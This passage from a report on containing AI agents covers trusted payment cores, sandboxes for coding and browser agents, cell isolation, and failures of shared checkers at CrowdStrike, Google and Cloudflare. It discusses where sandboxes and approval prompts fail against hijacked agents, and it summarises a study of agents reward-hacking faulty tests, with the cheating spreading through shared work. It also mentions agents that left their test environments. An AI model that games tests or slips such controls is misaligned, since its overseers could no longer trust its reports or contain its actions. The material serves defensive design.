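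The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has a longer public record of taking over from the "complex controller", which here is the human pilot. If the system predicts an imminent crash into the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

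Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the two counts date from different times. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these.

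This is good evidence for a fallback but weaker evidence for a small core. The manoeuvre is simple, but Lockheed Martin's programme manager describes the software that decides when to start it as a set of complex algorithms. The algorithms need precise navigation, a digital terrain map and data on the aircraft's performance.

The X-62A, a modified F-16, provides evidence from flights by AI pilots. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reports in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that machine-learning software first flew the plane in December 2022. Within a year of installing the AI, the team had it flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, as close as 2,000 feet apart at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

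An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's "safety trip system" let the team update an AI pilot with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. The Air Force Test Center says in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* that the aircraft's onboard protections have a 30-year record. The programme therefore resembles the proposal in running fast-changing AI within much older safety limits.

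But the number of changed lines doesn't show how often the limits had to intervene. Even if all 21 flights were free of safety failures, they could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 13% per flight. The accepted rate for the worst failures in commercial aviation is about one per billion flight hours.

In eight more flights in April 2026, AI agents used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. In a parallel programme, engineers were changing the safety rules as well as the AI. They installed another company's AI pilot and tested improved rules for keeping AI within limits set by the operator. They finished the ground tests for both programmes within three months, according to Bennet (2026) in a report for Executive Gov.

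In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 whose core software the engineers had not changed. The fallback is a pilot in the cockpit, who can take back control with a switch.

Run-time assurance is the wider approach in which a monitor limits a controller that engineers can't fully verify. The current standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones. It describes an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, and includes an AI autopilot as an example. These parts must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Engineers can then change the main controller after certification with fewer new approvals. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

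### When an AI agent has no safe action

Some computer systems have an obvious safe action, just as a car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify what a patient will do, but the pump can withhold a dangerous dose.

An AI agent may have no such option. Suppose the invoice agent has to send €1,800 to a supplier and then mark the invoice as paid. If the staff stop it between those steps, the invoice still appears unpaid, and the agent may pay it again when restarted. Or suppose it is moving 10,000 supplier records to a new database and deleting each old record as it goes. If the staff stop it after 4,000, neither database is complete, and payments to some suppliers may fail. Stopping one agent while the others keep working doesn't help if they need the work it left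 unfinished.

The monitor's prediction is also harder for an AI agent than for a car. A car can move only a limited distance toward a wall in half a second, and a monitor can use that limit to set its safety margin, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. An agent can delete a database with one command, so the monitor has to judge the command before it runs. Position and speed are enough to describe the car, but the effects of an email depend on who reads it and what they do next.

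### Reversible actions, delays and simpler programs

One proposed solution is to stop agents more gently and undo what they have done. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tests a hard stop, a spending limit, a pause for human approval, and a control that interrupts repetitive loops. Hemingway also recommends quarantine and rollback to a checkpoint, which is an earlier saved state. The experiments are small demonstrations on a personal blog, so they are more useful as examples of how to build such controls than as evidence of how well they work.

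Rollback suits data that the company controls. The agent could build the new supplier database without deleting the old one, and the payment system could keep using the old database until the staff had checked the new one. If the agent stopped partway, the staff could delete the unfinished database and would lose only time.

Payments are harder to reverse. Suppose the agent pays a supplier at 10:30 and the staff then restore the company's records from a 10:00 checkpoint. The payment disappears from the records, but the money has left the bank, so the rollback has to leave the core's log unchanged. If the core also writes each invoice number to its log before sending the payment, it can refuse to pay the same invoice twice. This check also solves the problem of the interrupted payment, and it adds only a simple comparison to the core. If the core fails after writing the entry but before sending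 the money, someone has to check with the bank.

Holding each payment before sending it is more reliable than seeking a refund afterwards, because a refund needs the recipient's cooperation and a fraudster won't give it. If staff check the queue every hour and need up to ten minutes to cancel a payment, a 70-minute hold gives them time to stop any payment they recognise as wrong. Most suppliers can wait that long, but the seller who needs a deposit at once can't. FLOWSH delays the effects of shell commands in a similar way.

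The company could also keep a much simpler invoice program as a fallback. If the monitor stopped the agent, this program would pay only the invoices that exactly matched an order and a delivery receipt, and leave the rest for the staff. Many suppliers would still be paid on time. The company would have to maintain the program and test it regularly, even though it would seldom need it.

Other tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint, are too hard for a short program, so the fallback has to be a person, who may need time to find out what the agent has already promised. For these tasks, the company could let the agent search the company's records and draft letters freely, but require a person to approve each letter before it goes out.

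## Isolating new capabilities so that failures stay small

Fallbacks and rollbacks reduce the harm after an agent goes wrong. A company can also decide in advance how many customers, or how much money, any one failure can affect. Cloud engineers calculate this limit when they divide a service into separate parts, and developers of AI agents now divide up files, network connections and accounts to limit the effects of failures too.

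### One cell out of N

A cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and data, that serves only some of the customers. A router sends each request to the right cell. If there are *N* cells of equal size and they fail independently, the failure of one cell affects 1/*N* of the customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) gives the example of 100 cells, where a failed cell affects 1% of customers.

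Dividing a service into cells doesn't by itself reduce the average harm. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. With a single copy, there is a 10% chance that everyone loses service. With ten cells, there is a 65% chance that at least one fails, but each failure affects only a tenth of the customers. Each customer's risk is 10% either way. AWS argues that cells also fail less often and recover faster, because engineers can test a small cell to its limits and have fewer machines to search when something breaks.

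Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with five copies, each with its own suppliers and a budget of €2,000 a day. An attacker who hijacks one copy can misspend at most €2,000 a day instead of €10,000. Ten copies with €1,000 each would halve that limit, but none of them could pay a €2,000 invoice. AWS describes the same constraint on cells, which have to be big enough for the largest workload. Small budgets also leave money unused, since one copy may run out by noon while another still has €1,500.

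### Shuffle sharding

Overlapping groups of workers can contain failures better than separate ones. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* starts with eight workers, such as servers, divided into four fixed pairs. If one customer sends a request that crashes any worker that handles it, the customer's software tries again on the other worker in the pair and crashes that one too. Everyone assigned to the pair, a quarter of all customers, then loses service.

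With shuffle sharding, each customer gets a random pair of workers, so there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. (AWS's older post gives 56 because it counts each pair twice.) Suppose the faulty customer has workers 1 and 4, and the other customers are spread evenly over the 28 pairs.

| A customer's pair includes | Pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crashed workers | 1 | 3.6% | No service |
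| One crashed worker | 12 | 42.9% | Has to use the other worker |
| Neither | 15 | 53.6% | None |

Only 1 in 28 customers loses service completely, instead of 1 in 4. But the 43% in the middle row depend on their software trying the second worker when the first doesn't answer, as AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* stresses. The surviving workers also need spare capacity, because the load on each rises by 29% if all customers send the same amount of work and split it evenly between their two workers.

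The advantage grows quickly with size. Choosing 5 workers out of 100 gives 75,287,520 combinations. If one customer crashes all five of its workers, 77% of the combinations contain none of the crashed workers, 21% contain one, and just under 2% contain two or more. Only customers with the same five workers lose service. If a million customers are assigned at random, there is about a 1.3% chance that any other customer has the same five. With 20 fixed groups of five, the same crash would cut off 50,000 customers.

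AWS uses this method in Route 53, its service for looking up the network addresses of websites. Each customer's domain gets four of 2,048 virtual servers, and AWS ensures that no two domains share more than two of them.

### Slack's move to cells

Slack ran its servers in several zones, or isolated data centres, so that one could fail without users noticing. On 30 June 2021, a faulty network link partly cut off one zone from the others, and users noticed the disruption. A single action, such as loading the messages in a channel, can require hundreds of calls between servers. Those servers were spread over all the zones, so users everywhere depended on the faulty one. Automatic checks worked poorly because servers inside the zone could still reach each other. Slack's engineers could see which zone was causing the trouble but had no quick way to take it out of use.

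Slack spent a year and a half changing its most critical services so that each one calls only services in its own zone. Engineers can now take a zone out of use by redirecting traffic where it enters the system. They aimed to move as much traffic as possible within five minutes, and they can send it back in steps of 1% to test whether the zone has recovered.

A faster response also makes a failure smaller. In *Blast Radius Reduction for large-scale distributed systems*, Tang counts an incident's duration as part of its blast radius. If a fault affects a third of users for ten minutes, the average user loses about three minutes of service. The first fault on that day in 2021 lasted 48 minutes.

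Cells are expensive to run, partly because they need more spare capacity. In a fixed pair of workers, each must be able to carry the pair's whole load, so both normally have to stay below half full. A pool of eight can survive the loss of one worker with only an eighth of its capacity spare. Tang also asks whether a team can split a 100-gigabyte cache into 1-gigabyte pieces, move customers between cells, and manage a hundred clusters of servers instead of one. In his slides, he advises against using cells for small systems.

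The 1/*N* figure can also be too optimistic. Begg and Kang (2025) point out in *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* that unequal cells cancel the benefit. If one of ten cells holds half the customers, its failure affects half of them. Every cell also depends on the router, so a fault there can reach everyone. AWS advises making the router as thin as possible and keeping business logic out of it, for much the same reasons that favour a small trusted core.

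A faulty update sent to every cell at once affects them all, as if *N* were 1. AWS therefore updates one cell first, then the others in waves, and returns to the old version at any sign of a problem. The company could update its five invoice agents in the same way, but they would still be more likely than ordinary cells to fail together. If they all use the same model, an instruction that fools one will probably fool the others, and a fraudster can email all five.

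### Sandboxes for coding and browser agents

A coding agent often runs on a computer that also holds passwords, private documents and other projects. Its developers can confine it to a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Commands the agent runs can change files only in the current project's folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. These limits also apply to any script the agent writes and runs.

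Anthropic says the sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out a secret key stored on the machine, and one with access to every file could easily break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

In the web version of Claude Code, the user's credentials for the code-hosting site GitHub never enter the sandbox. The agent has a restricted credential that only a proxy accepts. When the agent submits code, the proxy checks where the code is going, then attaches the real credential and sends the code on. The invoice agent's core protects access to the bank in the same way.

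OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It can write only in its workspace, where it still cannot change the project's version history or its own settings folder. In the cloud version, a setup program can use the network and any secrets it needs to install software, but the system removes the secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI (2026) requires its own staff to use the sandbox, and Codex needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar site.

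A browser agent is harder to confine because its job is to work across websites, often while the user is logged in to them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two lists of sites for each task. The agent can read sites on the first list, and can also click and type on sites on the second. A separate gating function, which is never exposed to untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant enough to add. The agent has no direct access to stored passwords, and Chrome asks the user before signing in to a site or opening a banking site. The first version tracked only the second list.

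These lists limit which sites a hijacked agent can visit, but not what it copies from one permitted site to another. If a task involves reading the user's email and filling in a shop's order form, the agent could still paste the email into the form.

Sandboxes for coding agents have gaps too. Anthropic warns that the sandbox for commands doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file tools or the programs that connect it to other services. Any permitted network access can also leak data that the agent can read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

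### Approval without reading

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's requests for approval by 84% in internal use. This figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Fewer requests might also lead people to read them more carefully. People pay less attention as requests accumulate, and *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that running several agents at once makes this worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier report by the company. The high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A quarter of interactive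 sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who were not told what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Still, even the early refusal rate was so low that reducing the number of requests probably wouldn't make approval reliable, so the sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

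An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands in Anthropic's test of its own product. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Such a classifier is a useful extra check inside a sandbox, which limits the damage from whatever the classifier misses.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

A sandbox controls which files an agent can open, but not how their contents affect the agent. If two agents share a file, one can influence the other without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

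In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this influence with programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to write code specifically to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task, so it couldn't interfere with other agents' files, but in most of the experiments it could read what they had submitted.

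In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and showed each agent the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

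Vaid didn't control which agents had cheating neighbours after the first round, so those two percentages alone don't prove that cheating spread by example. The smaller experiments are better evidence because Vaid chose what each agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the shared record raised the cheating rate of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 9% to 86%.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated as well. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. If the invoice agents could read the core's log, they might learn from each other's refused payments, so the company should not give them access to it. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected work from the record stops the spread.

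Warnings worked well if they came early. When a record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Starting a fresh agent for each task also seems to help. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had seen an empty record.

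It is uncertain how far these results apply to other agents. All the agents in the large networks used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem used in the networks was a cheat. The tasks were also unusual, because no program could pass without cheating.

Even so, the experiments show how shared text can spread a failure from one cell to the others. Suppose one invoice agent discovers that it can clear its queue faster by marking goods as received without checking, and records this in notes that the other four read. If they copy it, the company could lose the full €10,000 in a day instead of one agent's €2,000. Keeping each agent's notes separate would prevent this. If the agents have to exchange information, they could pass only fixed fields such as an invoice number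 and an amount, as Alhindi's extractor does.

### How a new tool could earn wider permissions

Suppose the company wants to add a tool that collects invoices from suppliers' websites. The tool could start with very little access and gain more in stages.

| Stage | What the tool may do | Support for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read saved copies of web pages, with no network access | Codex has a similar read-only mode, but its protective effect is unmeasured |
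| 2 | Write in its own folder, still offline | This is Codex's default, and Anthropic's sandbox reduced approval requests by 84% |
| 3 | Visit listed suppliers' sites through a proxy that holds the passwords | The design keeps passwords safe if the proxy works, but a permitted site can still leak data |
| 4 | Work for one of the five invoice agents, then for the others in turn | AWS and Slack make changes gradually, though not in controlled trials |
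| 5 | Request small payments to approved suppliers | Alhindi's tests show that narrow permissions stop many attacks |

The company might also require a person to approve anything beyond the current stage. The test with 1,053 people suggests this safeguard would be weak if requests were frequent. A reviewer would probably pay more attention to a few decisions, each about a whole stage, than to hundreds about single commands.

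It is less clear what should qualify a capability for the next stage. OpenAI logs what the Codex sandbox blocks and uses those logs to see where its rollout needs adjusting. A Codex user can move the agent from read-only to write access by marking a folder as trusted, which is a judgement about the folder rather than the agent's record. Vaid's results are a reason not to promote a tool that has only worked alone, because the same model behaved very differently once it saw other agents' work.

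A clean record can show that accidents are rare. If the tool handles 300 invoices without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on similar invoices is below 1%. This estimate doesn't cover attacks, because a fraudster may wait until the tool can request payments, so the sandbox and the payment limit have to stay in place at every stage.

A new version of the model should go back to an earlier stage. Moving a tool up or down only requires a policy change, so the company can do it often.

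## When the shared core itself fails

Separate cells keep one invoice agent's failure from reaching the other four, but all five agents send their payments through the same core. If the core crashes, no supplier gets paid. The main objection to a trusted core is that a single fault in it stops the whole system, because every part depends on it. Making the core impossible to bypass worsens the problem, because no work can continue without it.

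Three large outages between July 2024 and November 2025 happened this way. In each, the failed component checked or filtered what other software did. These components were probably much larger than the core Anderson had in mind, so the outages are better evidence about sharing a core than about how often a small one fails.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors a computer for signs of attack and can block malicious software. Part of Falcon runs as a driver in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

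CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates Falcon. New versions of the program go to CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which describe suspicious behaviour, used to go to all customers at once. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code.

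CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version of the program from February 2024. That version introduced a new type of rule with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every rule in the tests, and the first four rules of this type that customers received, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to look for the missing value.

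On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st input. An automatic validator had approved the rule because the validator was written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the driver had a list of only 20. It read past the end of the list, treated what it found as a memory address, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already stored it. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again ten days later.

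CrowdStrike then corrected the number of inputs and made the program check the length of its list before reading from it. It now releases new rules in stages, and customers can decide when and where to install them.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud passes customers' requests through a component called Service Control, which checks whether the customer may make the request and has enough quota left. A separate copy runs in each region and reads its policies from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied policy changes to every region almost instantly.

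Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reprints Google's full account. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The code could not handle blank fields, but the release appeared to go well because no policy called for the new check yet, so the code never ran. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

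Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built a switch to turn off the new check, and within 40 minutes of the start of the outage they had applied it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Service Control lacked the usual protection, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Google's status page was down too, so the first public notice came about an hour late.

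Google froze all changes to Service Control. It promised to spread policy data gradually, to keep new features switched off until engineers enable them in stages, and to let requests through when a check breaks.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's proxy is a program that sits between websites and their visitors. It receives each visitor's request, filters out attacks and passes on the rest. One module of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it bases the score on. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

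On 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this file to get finer control over who could use what (Cloudflare, 2025). As a side effect, a query began to return duplicate entries, and the file more than doubled in size. The proxy had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. It detected that the file was too long, but nobody had programmed a response, so it crashed.

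Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the proxy at the time. Unlike the new version, the old one kept passing traffic, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots may have turned away real people.

The permissions were reaching the database's servers gradually, so some files were good and others bad. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, and the engineers suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by using an older copy of the file. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was down.

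Less than three weeks later, a different configuration change stopped traffic for 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the company's response to both outages, which was mainly to release configuration changes as gradually as software updates.

### Slow code and fast data

| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
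|---|---|---|---|
| How new code went out | To staff, early adopters, then everyone | Region by region | To staff, then to growing shares of customers |
| Data that triggered the failure | A detection rule | A quota policy | A list of bot features |
| How the data went out | To all customers at once | To all regions within seconds | To the whole network within seconds |
| Main recovery | About ten days | 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes | About three hours |

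All three companies changed the program gradually but updated the data it read all at once. The gradual release gave false reassurance because a staged release tests new code only against the data in use at the time. CrowdStrike's flaw was on customers' machines for 142 days and Google's was in place for 14, and neither did any harm until the data that triggered it arrived. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company that Dubie quotes, finds that infrastructure failures tend to stay in one region, whereas configuration errors usually hit every region together.

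Separating mechanism from policy therefore protects a core less than it might seem to. A core whose program has not changed for five years can still behave differently if it reads a new policy or configuration. Keeping the program stable offers little assurance unless the policy and configuration also rarely change.

The company cannot stop adding suppliers, but some additions are riskier than others. Adding a supplier in the same format as 400 others uses code that the core runs every day. The first supplier with a foreign currency, or a list ten times its usual length, may trigger code that has never run outside a test. The data behind all three outages was unusual in this way: a rule with an input that no earlier rule had used, a policy that called for a check no earlier policy had needed, and a file far larger than normal. The company could let staff make routine entries freely and treat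 unusual ones as changes to the core.

### Safer ways to change what the core reads

If CrowdStrike had sent its rule to 1% of those machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million, as long as someone noticed before the next stage. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses a change that causes trouble. For one Cloudflare service, free customers get each change first and the most critical customers get it last. Cloudflare released changes to that service this way more than 50 times in one week in 2026, so staged changes can still be frequent.

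Staging slows urgent changes. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both distributed data quickly because attackers adapt quickly, although Cloudflare concluded after its outages that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. When the company adds a supplier to its list, it can take a day to test the update on one agent. But it needs to remove a supplier immediately if a fraudster has taken over the supplier's account, so removals need a faster route, perhaps with a cap on how many can go through at once.

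A staged release also fails if the damage appears too late. In October 2025, a faulty configuration disrupted Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering web traffic. *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, a post on mohitmishra786's personal blog, explains that servers reported a healthy status before a delayed clean-up step crashed them. The repairs Microsoft lists are consistent with this account. They include adding stages with longer waits and processing each configuration immediately instead of deferring part of the work.

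Checking data before release would catch many faults, but the checker can share the program's mistakes. CrowdStrike's validator compared the rule with the same wrong definition that the rule's writers had used. Running each new rule through the actual program is safer, and CrowdStrike now does this in testing. Microsoft told customers that its automatic checks had also failed to block the bad deployment, according to The Stack. Cloudflare's check correctly rejected the file, but the proxy also needed a safe way to continue afterward.

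Blank values need particular care, since they caused a further outage in 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up task meant to remove only the blocks of addresses marked for deletion. Its request for that list left one value blank, so the software returned every block.

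The task deleted blocks one after another, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 were offline. Restoring all the offline blocks took more than four hours, because Cloudflare had no saved state it could quickly return to and different customers had lost different settings. The task was part of Cloudflare's own programme to make changes safer. Cloudflare now plans to stop deletions automatically when they are too fast or too numerous. The invoice agent's core should likewise refuse a payment when the payment limit is blank, because a programmer could easily let a blank mean "no limit".

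Copies of the core help only if they don't share the cause of the failure. Google had a copy of Service Control in every region, but they all read the same policy. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a fault in one region had worldwide effects because global services, including the one that manages permissions, depended on that region.

A power failure at a London data centre in October 2026 shows that a backup can fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the site had an active controller and a standby one to start its generators. Both ran the same program and used the same sensors, which detected voltage on a supply line that staff had disconnected for repairs. Neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out about seven minutes later. Two separately written controllers might have behaved differently, but Cloudflare's two proxies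 were different programs and both failed on the same bad file.

Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale" as a fallback, which means that if the proxy cannot read a new configuration, it keeps using the last good one. This would probably have prevented the November outage, which ended only when engineers put an old file back. But old settings can be dangerous for a permission check. If the core rejects today's supplier list because of a formatting error, it will keep paying a fraudster whom staff removed this morning. The core should alert staff as soon as it rejects a list, and stop using the old one after a fixed time.

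### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft has been working on a way to keep security products from crashing Windows. CrowdStrike said its kernel driver lets Falcon see every program that starts and every file that changes, block malware before it runs, and start before ordinary programs do. In August 2024, it said that a robust security product on Windows still needed a kernel driver for at least some of these functions, and promised to move functions out of the kernel as Windows made that possible.

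Microsoft's replacement is the Windows endpoint security platform, which gives security companies other ways to provide these protections. Microsoft's *What's next* announced its general release for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft says it aims to reduce reliance on kernel components, so some may remain.

This is the microkernel designers' argument applied to security software. If an ordinary program reads past the end of a list, Windows can close that program and keep running. The platform is too new to have a record of preventing outages. It also doesn't remove the need for staged releases, because a bad rule could still disable the security program on every machine at once, leaving Windows running without that protection.

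### Failing open and failing closed

When a check stops working, the system can either let requests through (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). Google chose to make Service Control fail open, and Cloudflare concluded that its proxy should have let traffic pass when the bot module broke. Failing open makes sense for quotas and bot scores because the service keeps running, though some customers may exceed their quotas and some bots may get in.

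Service Control also decides whether requests are authorised, and an hour of unauthorised access could be far worse than an hour's outage. Google plans to split it into modules, which would allow the quota check to fail open and the authorisation check to fail closed. During Cloudflare's November outage, the product that controls logins to customers' internal applications failed closed. Many people could not work, but no failed login gave anyone access to an application.

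The choice depends on three quantities. Let *D* be the cost of delaying legitimate requests during an outage, *q* the chance that a harmful request arrives in that time, and *L* the loss if it goes through. Failing open costs less on average only if

*qL* < *D*.

Suppose the invoice agent's core is down for three hours, and late payments cost the company €100 in fees and staff time. Without the core there is no payment limit, so a single fraudulent request could take everything in the account, say €200,000. Failing open is then cheaper only if *q* is below 1 in 2,000. An accidental outage on a quiet afternoon might meet that condition. But failing open also gives fraudsters a reason to look for a request that crashes the core, and if one of them finds it, *q* is close to 1, because the fraudster can crash the core and then ask for the money.

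| Part of the invoice system | If it fails open | If it fails closed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee check and payment limit | Anyone can receive any amount | Payments wait | Closed |
| Log | Payments leave no record | Payments wait | Closed |
| Stop switch | Agents may continue after a stop | Agents pause | Closed |
| Quota on database searches | The database may slow down | Agents cannot look up orders | Open |
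| Content filter outside the core | Hidden instructions reach the model, but the payment limit holds | Emails wait | Closed, unless the mail is urgent |

The case for failing closed is stronger for agents that can do more than pay invoices. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that some agents had left their test environments, and a barrier that opens whenever it crashes would not reliably contain such an agent.

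A shared AI safety check has already caused an outage. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of the filtering service behind all its Gemini models, and the service lost capacity. According to Google Cloud, customers received error messages for nearly two hours until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. The filter in effect failed closed for those requests, because they failed instead of going through unfiltered. Switching to another Gemini model would not have helped, since they all depended on the same filter.

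Even failing open is safe only for a while. In July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with the equipment that controls it. According to Google's timeline, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), the network failed open as planned, and at 07:39 engineers saw no effect on customers. At 07:50, the network's layout changed. Traffic then took poor routes, which caused congestion and lost data.

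A core that fails closed can also lock out the people who need to repair it. Cloudflare's security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed during both 2025 outages. The company has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. The invoice company could give two managers a separate bank login that requires both of them to approve an urgent payment. Because that login bypasses the core, it belongs to the trusted computing base, and no agent should be able to reach it. The managers would also have to enter each payment in the core's log before the agents restart, or the core could pay the same invoice again.

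## Proving the core correct, and what each change then costs

CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines because none of them used the kind of rule that triggered it. Testers can try only some inputs, but a machine-checked proof can cover all of them. For a long time, this method, called formal verification, was practical only for small programs, which gave designers another reason to keep a core small. But whoever changes the program also has to repair the proof.

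### How the seL4 proof works

The best-known proof of this kind covers the seL4 microkernel. The 2009 paper *seL4* describes the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, an executable specification adds the data structures and exact steps, and the C code is the program that runs. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run. The executable specification makes it search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code does the same search using linked lists.

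The researchers proved that the executable specification follows the abstract one, and that the C code follows the executable one. "Follows" means that the more detailed version never does anything the simpler version rules out. To prove this, they defined a relation *R* that holds when a state *s* of the detailed version matches a state *σ* of the simpler one. They then showed, for every step from *s* to *s*′ that the detailed version can take:

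if *R*(*s*, *σ*), then the simpler version can step from *σ* to some *σ*′ with *R*(*s*′, *σ*′).

So if the two versions match at the start, they match after every later step. The proof assumes nothing about what programs outside the kernel do, so it covers hostile ones. As long as its assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash, loop forever or write past the end of a list.

The seL4 researchers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries. They expected that building and proving a similar kernel in future would take about eight person-years, compared with four for building one by ordinary methods without a proof. At the same ratio of proof to code, a 300-line payment check would need about 7,000 lines of proof, though simpler code should need less.

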